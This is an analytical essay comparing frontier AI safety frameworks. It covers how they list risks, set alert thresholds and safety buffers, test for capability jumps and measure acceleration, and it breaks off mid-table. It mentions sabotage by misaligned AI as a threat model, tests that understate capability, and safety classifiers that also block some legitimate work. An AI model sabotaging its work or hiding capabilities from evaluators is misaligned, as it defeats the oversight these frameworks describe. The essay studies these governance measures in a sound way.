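The bank-wrecking model would reach neither kind of level. Google states that it will deem the risk of such a model acceptable, because the model "should not possess the capabilities" that the harmful scenarios require. This reasoning holds for the scenarios Google has written down, but none of them is about banks.

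A sudden leap in general ability might still attract attention. Google compares later versions of a model with earlier ones, partly on general benchmarks, and can order a new assessment if the improvement is large enough to undermine its earlier judgement. But the new assessment measures the model against the same listed levels, so it would cover the same risks as before.

Google says it continues to assess whether severe risks could arise in other domains and will update its approach as appropriate. It doesn't say who looks for these risks, how often, or what they would have to find for Google to add a domain. Google also monitors models after release, so a failed attack on one small bank could alert it in time.

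### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, names four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The third threshold covers AI systems in high-stakes settings that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

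Anthropic's four thresholds don't include cybersecurity, although OpenAI and Google both list it. Anthropic may still assess it, since the thresholds are only the minimum that its risk reports must cover. It also handles many other harms through its Usage Policy. Anthropic appears to set a higher bar for severity than OpenAI. It generally uses "catastrophic" to mean existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so it's unclear whether the failure of several large banks would count.

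Anthropic's research threshold comes closest to covering dangers that nobody has named. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company's evaluations focus only on AI research, partly because the other fields are harder to assess and partly because faster AI research could bring on all the listed threats "(and more)" very quickly.

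Anthropic uses a model's ability to do AI research as a stand-in for a wide range of dangers, and separately tests whether progress is speeding up. This should help with dangers that come from a general surge in ability. It would do little about a model that gained one dangerous skill, such as the ability to wreck a bank, but remained mediocre at AI research. Weapons development is a more realistic example, because Anthropic has named it as a field where rapid automation would be dangerous and has put off evaluating that automation.

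Anthropic goes further on disclosure. Each risk report must include the criteria the company used to choose its threat models, an assessment of each threat, and an overall assessment of risk. A banker who thought financial collapse met the criteria could publicly ask why it was missing. An unexplained list would give outsiders no criteria to cite, though this check still depends on someone like the banker reading the report.

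| Policy | Entry test | Listed domains | Probability in the entry test | Provision for unlisted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five criteria | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement; five Research Categories | None | Periodic review; Research Categories for dangers that fail the criteria |
| Google, April 2026 | Main foreseeable paths to severe harm | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | No figure; domains where risks seem "most likely" | Continuing assessment of other domains |
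| Anthropic, July 2026 | Criteria that each risk report must state | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | None required | Overall risk assessment in each report |

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of these policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and "we may consider" earned less credit than "we will". The researchers work at SaferAI, which had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its policy.

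Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. OpenAI scored 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft 18 and xAI 16. These scores measure written commitments, so a careful company that writes little down would score poorly. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for whatever harm they can find, in research from 2022, but such work earned credit in the study only if the company had committed to it in its framework.

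None of the twelve companies scored above 10 per cent on finding unknown risks. Amazon and G42 hinted that red-teaming might reveal new dangers, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for discovering a new category of risk. None published probability or severity scores for the risks it had already identified.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it matched the best company on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but this would not fix their handling of unknown risks, because no company had a good provision for them.

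Meta and xAI did best at describing how harm might come about. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and writes threat scenarios for each. In one, a model compromises a fully patched company network from start to finish without human help. Meta also publishes entry criteria, which OpenAI drew on for its own five criteria. Meta's scenarios would make a listed danger easier to judge, but they would not help with the bank-wrecking model unless Meta had already identified bank failures as a catastrophic outcome.

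xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft policy from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Microsoft, Cohere and Naver each scored 7 per cent on identifying risks, the lowest score.

Few companies explained why they left a risk out. Cohere, an exception, said it excluded nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because studies of their likelihood were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

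Some of the scores describe policies that companies have since replaced. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with a third version in February 2026, and Google published version 3.1 of its policy after the scoring ended. Anthropic would probably now gain marks for explaining its choice of risks. Google's statement about other domains might earn little on unknown risks, because the study scored companies on having a process and the statement expresses only an intention. OpenAI's score should stand until the company finishes rewriting its policy.

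### Do the lists imply too much confidence?

The sharpest criticism of the lists comes from Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, but it gives their views, not the institute's. They reviewed policies from December 2023 to early 2025. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have since issued newer versions, though Google's still uses the phrase "main foreseeable paths".

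One essay compares developing frontier AI to walking into a minefield. Anyone crossing it should avoid the mines they can detect, improve their detector, and allow for the mines it misses. According to the essay, most companies try to avoid the mines they can detect, and some do research that could improve the detector, but companies largely don't allow for the mines it misses.

Some critics mainly object that companies identify individual risks without estimating the total. Suppose a company lists five dangers and its safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe from each to 0.1 per cent a year, while everything missing from the list adds another 1 per cent. The total is then about 1.5 per cent a year. If the company spends heavily and halves every risk on its list, the total falls only to about 1.25 per cent.

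Nobody knows whether 1 per cent is close to correct, but a company that releases a model because it has addressed the risks on its list is acting as if the figure were very small. Collman and colleagues want the company to publish an estimate that includes dangers it hasn't identified, and to stop if the total exceeds the expected benefits.

In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations carried a substantial amount of risk. Yet it left persuasion out of the policy's commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". A company can hardly show that a risk is insubstantial if it doesn't understand it. Anthropic's 2026 policy instead requires it to state how it chose its threat models, which is a more modest promise and easier to keep.

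Anthropic omits persuasion and Cohere omits nuclear risks for similar reasons, because they don't yet understand those dangers well enough. OpenAI's measurability criterion can exclude dangers on the same grounds. This is defensible for any single danger, since a test that nobody trusts is a poor basis for halting a release, but applying it to a whole list tends to remove the dangers most likely to surprise the company.

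The main argument for lists is that outsiders can check only specific promises. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical cybersecurity threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that threshold by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An outside tester with access to the model could judge whether it had done so. If OpenAI instead promised to halt whenever a model seemed dangerous in some unforeseen way, nobody could prove that it had broken the promise.

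Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. Anthropic now asks for strong arguments that a system is safe instead of setting detailed requirements in advance, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

OpenAI used to have a category for unknown unknowns. When thezvi scored GPT-4 Turbo from 1 (low risk) to 4 (critical), he gave it 2.2 in that category, his highest score in any of the five. His guess may have been reasonable, but OpenAI could not have run a test to show that it was wrong.

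Collman and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would dispute any number a company published. They reply that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing, and that NASA publishes estimates of catastrophic failure. The comparison is only partly fair, because NASA's engineers can build an estimate from components they have tested, which is impossible for dangers no one has imagined. A figure for those dangers could still be useful as a statement of the company's belief, since the company would have to justify going ahead despite a 1 per cent risk, or explain how it could know that the risk was only one in a million.

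Much of the disagreement is about how large the unlisted risk is. Collman and colleagues think that superintelligent AI, built with today's understanding, would most likely lead to disaster. They compare the problem to cybersecurity, where defending 99 per cent of the weak points may stop only 1 per cent of attacks, because attackers look for the rest. That comparison fits a hacker or a model working against its developers better than it fits an ability like wrecking banks, which may do no harm until somebody discovers it. Someone who thinks that any catastrophe has to pass through a few known bottlenecks, such as the scarce expertise needed for a new biological weapon, could reasonably believe that a short list covers most of the risk.

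A company can also make a specific promise without naming the harm. It could promise that after any large rise in a model's general ability, a team will spend three weeks before release looking for dangerous uses outside the listed domains, and will publish which fields it checked. Outsiders could check whether the team did this, though the team might still miss a danger, such as one to banks.

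## How thresholds, test schedules and safety margins are meant to catch a jump

A promise to act once a model shows a dangerous ability does little good if the developer finds out too late. Developers therefore test their models repeatedly and set an alert threshold below the capability threshold, the point at which the danger begins. The distance between the two is the safety buffer. Similarly, if food in the wholesaler's cold store starts to spoil at −10 °C, an alarm set at −14 °C would give the manager time to call for the refrigerated lorries.

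This procedure lets developers do without a likelihood score, but the size of the buffer is still an implicit forecast that models won't improve by more than that amount before the next test.

### Google's alert thresholds

Before first releasing a frontier model outside the company, Google compares the model's abilities with its Critical Capability Levels, although it may skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. The assessment relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which test for the threats Google has identified. Evaluators try to give the model the extra software and computing power that a capable user would give it, because it may do worse without them.

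Google designs each alert threshold to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one, staff work out how close it is to the critical level, consult outside experts if needed, and write a response plan. Most plans strengthen the security of the model's weights and the safeguards on its use.

Google's comparison of later versions of a model with earlier ones takes less work. Google does it after a round of post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of data, and may include short forms of the early warning evaluations. If Google skips those, it could miss a jump in one dangerous skill that hardly affects scores on general benchmarks.

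Google may also test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the "safety buffer is no longer adequate". The framework gives no figure for the buffer or for the rate of progress that would make it inadequate, so outsiders can't tell when Google should make these changes.

### How large the buffer has to be

Outsiders can still work out what a buffer must cover. Let A be the alert threshold and C the capability threshold, so that the buffer is b = C − A. In the worst case, a model scores just below A and nobody responds. Its true ability may exceed its score by an amount e, because the testers failed to bring out everything it could do. During the T months before the next test, the developer's models improve at the usual rate of g a month, and there may also be a sudden extra gain, J. Just before the next test, their ability could be as high as:

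A + e + gT + J

The warning comes in time only if this is no higher than C, which means:

gT + J + e ≤ b

Progress is easiest to measure in months of normal progress, which makes g equal to 1. In the illustrative figures below, the developer tests every three months, its tests understate ability by one month of progress, and its buffer is five months of progress. In the second column, eight months of progress occur in two calendar months, which is six more than usual.

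| Months of normal progress | Ordinary quarter | Quarter with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Usual progress, gT | 3 | 3 |
| Extra gain, J | 0 | 6 |
| Under-measurement, e | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |
| Buffer, b | 5 | 5 |
| Result | The next test gives a warning in time | Models cross the threshold unseen |

With tests every three months and a safety margin equal to four months of normal progress, an ordinary quarter leaves one month of margin. A jump that adds more than one month's worth of progress between tests would take models past the threshold before the next test. For example, if models start improving at four times the usual rate right after a test, they reach the threshold in one month and stay above it for two more months before anyone tests them.

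More frequent tests help when the gain is spread over time. In this example, monthly tests would have been just enough, because four months of progress between tests plus one month of under-measurement equals the five-month buffer. But if all eight months of progress came from a single training run, the gain and the under-measurement would total nine months, even with tests the day before and the day after the run. The developer would then need a nine-month buffer or a way to test the model during training.

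A developer that tests every model before release would find the jump before the public could use the model. Until then, the danger is mostly inside the company, where staff may already be using the model and a thief could steal its weights. The company may also have no suitable safeguards ready, and would then have to delay the release or build them in a hurry.

The inequality covers only the warning, but safeguards also take time to build. If they take two months and training continues, the ordinary quarter needs a buffer of six months instead of four, so a buffer of five is too small. If the developer pauses training while it builds them, it doesn't need the extra two months. A credible promise to pause therefore partly substitutes for a larger buffer. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the wording that implied such a promise, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on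 the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

With quarterly tests, Google's clause on faster progress would take effect too late to catch the jump. A developer measures the rate of progress by comparing tests, so the first clear sign of the jump would be the result that showed a model already over the threshold. The clause is more useful if the faster pace continues. If progress ran at twice the usual rate, the developer in the example could keep its five-month buffer by testing every two months instead of every three.

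Google can also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low. But if the developer in the example raised its threshold by two months of progress, the buffer would shrink to three months, which is too small even for an ordinary quarter.

### Why tests understate what a model can do

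Many models refuse dangerous requests, which can make them look less capable than they are. OpenAI therefore runs its tests on a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software it has. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

Even simple methods can make a large difference to test results. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, in an October 2024 review of its policy's first year that remains on its policy page, that some tests had left out basic techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, where the model works through a problem in steps, and best-of-N, where testers let the model try several times and keep the best attempt. If a model succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1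 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent. A tester who allowed only one attempt could badly underestimate what a user who can recognise a successful answer would get from repeated attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and began to track such gaps.

Tests probably underestimate a model's capabilities most when it is unlike earlier models, because testers have had little practice in getting the best from it. A large jump in capability may therefore come with a large test error, and the two add up in the inequality. A buffer based on test errors for earlier models could be too small because both the jump and the error are larger than before.

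### From fixed intervals to judgement

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closest to publishing the numbers in the inequality. The company was to test after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or three months of post-training improvements, and its tests were to leave a sixfold buffer. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

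These quantities multiply, so if capability rises fourfold between tests, only a factor of 1.5 remains of the sixfold buffer to cover both any jump and any under-measurement. Anthropic's current policy gives a ninefold rise in a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a 1.5-fold rise takes a little over two months.

The fixed numbers lasted about a year. In its review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later. A smooth trend means that J is close to zero, so Anthropic was relying on an assumption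 that would be false if abilities jumped.

The revised policy kept the fourfold trigger, extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold requirement. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Rushed tests can miss abilities, but in the illustrative example a six-month interval would exceed the five-month buffer even if the tests were perfect. Instead of keeping a fixed buffer, Anthropic asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold and to estimate informally how further work might change the results.

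OpenAI's policy requires tests when certain events occur, rather than on a fixed schedule. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only its own staff will use it. A major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them retrain it, can also require a new assessment. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. A group of company leaders then reviews the results and can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

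Testing triggered by events suits a company that releases models at irregular intervals, and OpenAI says it now releases better models more often. But one of OpenAI's triggers is an "unexpectedly significant" increase in the abilities of a minor update. Someone has to notice the increase before the policy requires the tests that would measure it properly. If the update looks routine, a jump could go unexamined until users find it.

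OpenAI can also test a model during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, but a sudden jump is hard to forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success). This would put a check close to the point where a jump can happen, though OpenAI was still working on the rules and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

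### Reports follow a different clock

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, but that interval doesn't show how often it tests its models. Its current policy sets deadlines for publication but no fixed interval for tests, so it could test every day between reports.

| Policy | When the company tests | When it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Before the first outside release of a frontier model; again if a later version has materially changed | Aims to tell governments if a model over a critical level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
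| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed interval | Risk report every 3 to 6 months; extra analyses for some models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before each covered deployment; sometimes during development | Results published with major deployments |

Anthropic's extra analyses are meant to cover jumps between reports. The company must publish one if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed for the main risks. If it concludes that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion. In the example of a jump, models made four months of normal progress in about 30 days, so the company could already have a more capable model by the time it published the analysis.

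The deadline also depends on Anthropic's judgement. If staff wrongly conclude that a new internal model isn't much more dangerous than the last, the 30-day period never starts. If the company considers a released model only a small improvement, it can wait until the next risk report to cover it. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. However, Anthropic would normally publish the model's system card at release.

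The six-month schedule in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also applies to reports. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the published assessment of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. Separately, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed.

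Late publication mainly hurts outsiders, such as a hospital that could have strengthened its computer security or a government that could have asked questions. The company can still act on its own results. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's inclusion of internal models in its reports, since a model can be dangerous before release. They also point out that Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to leave out, and that the policy requires independent review only under narrow conditions.

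### When a company cannot rule out danger

As a model gets closer to a threshold, tests often stop showing clearly whether the model has crossed it. A developer can wait for proof that it has, or apply the stronger safeguards as soon as the developer can't rule out a crossing.

Suppose a test could be wrong by one month of progress in either direction. A developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold acts when the score is one month above it, because only then is the model's true ability certain to be over the threshold. A developer that acts once it can't rule out a crossing acts when the score is one month below. The second developer therefore responds two months of progress earlier, and this difference grows with the test's margin of error.

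Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a rule of this kind, which required the company to apply a higher standard of protection if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. The next standard up was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its weapons threshold was much like the lower of the two in Anthropic's current policy, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

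When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below that threshold. But the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, which served as an early warning, and the company expected later models to come close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to prepare the stronger protections for its next most advanced model, even if it had not established that they were needed.

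That next model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on several weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller improvement, did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed it.

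The protections were meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Separate AI models called classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers as they appeared, and blocked a narrow range of information that could help with biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to find ways around the classifiers. *Activating ASL3 protections* lists more than 100 security controls for protecting the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit and would be easier to catch.

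Anthropic had about three months between the two releases, but it had already researched the classifiers and had tested them with outside researchers the year before. A company surprised by a danger for which it had no such research would probably need longer, and the cautious rule would then require it to apply safeguards that didn't yet exist.

The same problem affects the next level up. To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to rule out a need for ASL-4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company's May 2025 policy still had no public definition. Anthropic replied that a later revision had replaced the 2023 policy. In March 2025 it had described a higher threshold for weapons, so it had a level of ability to test against, but it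 had not publicly described the safeguards it would need if a model jumped that far.

OpenAI does something similar. Coulton (2025), in a short Bloomberg notice titled *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI has since confirmed that it has treated models as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they were but couldn't rule it out.

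### The price of false alarms

If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic used protections it didn't need. The classifiers required extra computing power, which Anthropic described as moderate, and they sometimes blocked legitimate work. A classifier that wrongly stops one legitimate conversation in a thousand would stop 10,000 out of ten million. Anthropic tried to limit the damage by exempting some organisations it had vetted, and it kept the option to remove the protections if it found the model was below the threshold.

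The caution is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million, and the expected loss from releasing a model that is over the threshold without them is $5 billion. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having when the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1 per cent. If they would prevent only half of it, that chance must exceed 2 per cent. A response that costs $1 billion, such as a long pause in training, would need a chance of at least 20 per cent even if it prevented the whole loss.

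These figures are invented, but they show why "cannot rule out" is incomplete as a rule. Nobody can rule out anything entirely, so staff must decide how small a chance they will accept, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes that number. These policies avoid probabilities in their lists of dangers, but staff need one to apply this rule. Two companies could both follow it while one acts at a 1 per cent chance and the other at 20 per cent.

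The judgement can also depend on how burdensome the response would be. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because thresholds with very burdensome consequences had given it an incentive not to declare them crossed. The cautious rule is therefore likely to be more reliable when the safeguards are ready and easy to apply, as they largely were for Opus 4, than when caution means stopping work.

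The record is too short to show how often these alarms are false. OpenAI used the rule for its Astra model in August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and confirmed less than a month later that Astra had crossed the threshold. A false alarm can be harder to confirm, because a company that keeps its safeguards in place has little reason to finish proving it didn't need them.

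The rule also becomes less informative if models stay near a threshold for a long time. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Instead of relying on those judgements alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. If a company can no longer rule out a crossing for any new model, it will apply the safeguards every time, and their use will no longer show whether a model is just below the threshold or has jumped far beyond it.

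## How system cards and risk reports measure a jump in capability

If a company applies stronger safeguards to every new model, it needs another way to distinguish a jump in capability from an ordinary improvement. One way is to extend the trend from earlier models and measure how far the new model exceeds it. Anthropic first published such a measurement in April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. The measurement depended heavily on which models and tests were included, and outside analysts got different results.

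### Years of progress at the old rate

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, measures jumps in time. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers divide the latest gain by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtract the years the gain actually took:

jump in years = gain ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If a measure stays flat for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the jump is zero, because the gain only returns the measure to its earlier trend.

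AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in technology. Ten events clearly jumped more than a century ahead of an established trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. But AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that made neural networks popular, was less than ten years ahead on its error rate, and chess programs made no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The group picked trends that it expected to contain jumps, so its results give at best a rough upper limit on how common jumps are.

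How far a jump is ahead of the trend can depend heavily on what is measured. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster than exponentially.

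AI moves too fast for a scale that starts at ten years, but the same arithmetic works in months.

### Turning many benchmarks into one score

Tracking a trend also requires a measure that stays useful for years, and a single benchmark seldom does. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark is saturated and can't separate a good model from a better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview therefore uses an adapted version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the original index.

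The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to compare people who have sat different exams. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. In a common form of the method, the expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

The number *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so a model can get an ability score even if it has taken only some of the tests.

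The same formula shows why easy tests are of little use for measuring strong models. With a = 1, models two, four and six points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88, 98 and 99.8 per cent respectively. The last two models are as far apart in ability as the first two, but their scores differ by less than two percentage points, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference.

Anthropic's version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few benchmarks and models appear in both sets of results, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's figures without its private scores.

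Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error. Anthropic estimated that margin by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks.

### The slope ratio

Anthropic looks for acceleration by plotting the index over time for each of its models that set a new company high. It picks one model as the breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means progress has continued at the same rate, and a ratio of 2 means the rate has doubled.

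If five models released at equal intervals score 100, 104, 108, 112 and 124, the first three gains are 4 points each and the last is 12. Each slope in the table runs from the first score in its stretch to the last, and the breakpoint belongs to both stretches.

| Breakpoint | Earlier gain per interval | Later gain per interval | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth model (112) | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Third model (108) | 4 | (124 − 108) ÷ 2 = 8 | 2 |
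| Second model (104) | 4 | (124 − 104) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 | about 1.7 |

The scores are the same in every row. An earlier breakpoint averages the one large gain with ordinary ones, which lowers the ratio.

Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and found that capability grew 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the breakpoint as before it. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, it rose only from 15.5 to 28.8.

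Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the bend would disappear. It repeated the calculation as of each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The bend remained, but its size varied a good deal. Anthropic was most worried about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

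Even a perfectly measured score could not show whether the pace of progress had changed permanently. In the example, the old trend predicted 116 for the fifth model, so a score of 124 puts it two intervals ahead. The first five scores fit either a single jump or a lasting increase in pace exactly. The sixth model should score about 128 if there was a single jump, or 136 if progress is now three times as fast.

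The ratio also stays high for a while after a single jump. If the sixth model scores 128, the ratio with a break at the fourth model is still 2, although the latest gain was an ordinary 4 points. AI Impacts generally waits for two large gains in a row before it expects the faster rate to continue. Sometimes the faster rate does continue. After a new class of superconductors appeared in 1987, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

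Anthropic's next measurement left open whether Mythos Preview was a single jump. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced shortly after Mythos Preview, the company put Opus 4.7 1 point above the old trend line and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. At the old rate of about 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is roughly five months of progress, as much as the whole safety buffer in the earlier example of quarterly tests. Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend, which might suggest a single jump. But the slope ratio counts only models that set a new high, and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview.

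### What would count as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic tracks the slope mainly to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research, which could then speed up further. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its models can cross the threshold for automated research in either of two ways. They could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or they could bring about "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

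- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- Automated research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a ninefold rise in effective compute each year, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold rise (9 × 9) in one year. If the index goes up by the same number of points for each ninefold rise, an 81-fold rise in one year would give a slope ratio of 2.

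Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the threshold in its policy is a doubling of progress in capabilities. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough to meet it, although the policy's earlier wording could have meant either.

Most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 is above 2, so the verdict on Mythos Preview depended on what had caused the bend. Anthropic asks about the cause because more staff or more computing power can also raise the pace, without AI speeding up AI research. It uses the overall pace mainly to rule out acceleration by AI, arguing that AI can't have accelerated progress if progress hasn't accelerated.

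That inference fails if research is getting harder. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it at its old level. AI would then have doubled the pace, but the slope ratio would be 1. Anthropic's models would not cross the threshold either, because the new pace must also be twice the fastest earlier one.

The test is also a poor way to detect jumps in general. A model five months ahead of the trend may become dangerously good at hacking before anyone has prepared for it, whether people or machines made the discovery behind the jump.

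### Why Anthropic credited human researchers

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. One was that its staff interviewed the people behind the advances they could identify, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic calls this the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public, because the research is sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail.

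The timing also indicates that Mythos Preview did not cause the bend. The slope up to its release reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier and weaker models. Its own effect on research would appear only in later models, and the timing doesn't show what that effect will be.

In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits that looking mainly at positive claims could bias this check, and it might have missed contributions that nobody had claimed.

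Anthropic's argument about productivity is more open to dispute. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their answers varied widely. Anthropic argued that overall progress had not doubled, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that progress would double only if productivity rose roughly ten times further, to about 40 times the level without AI.

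Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much higher estimate. It estimates that if AI made research labour four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To compare the two estimates, suppose the rate of progress is u<sup>k</sup>, where u is the productivity multiplier and k measures how strongly progress responds to it.

| Estimate | k | Progress if u = 4 | Productivity needed to double progress |
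|---|---|---|---|
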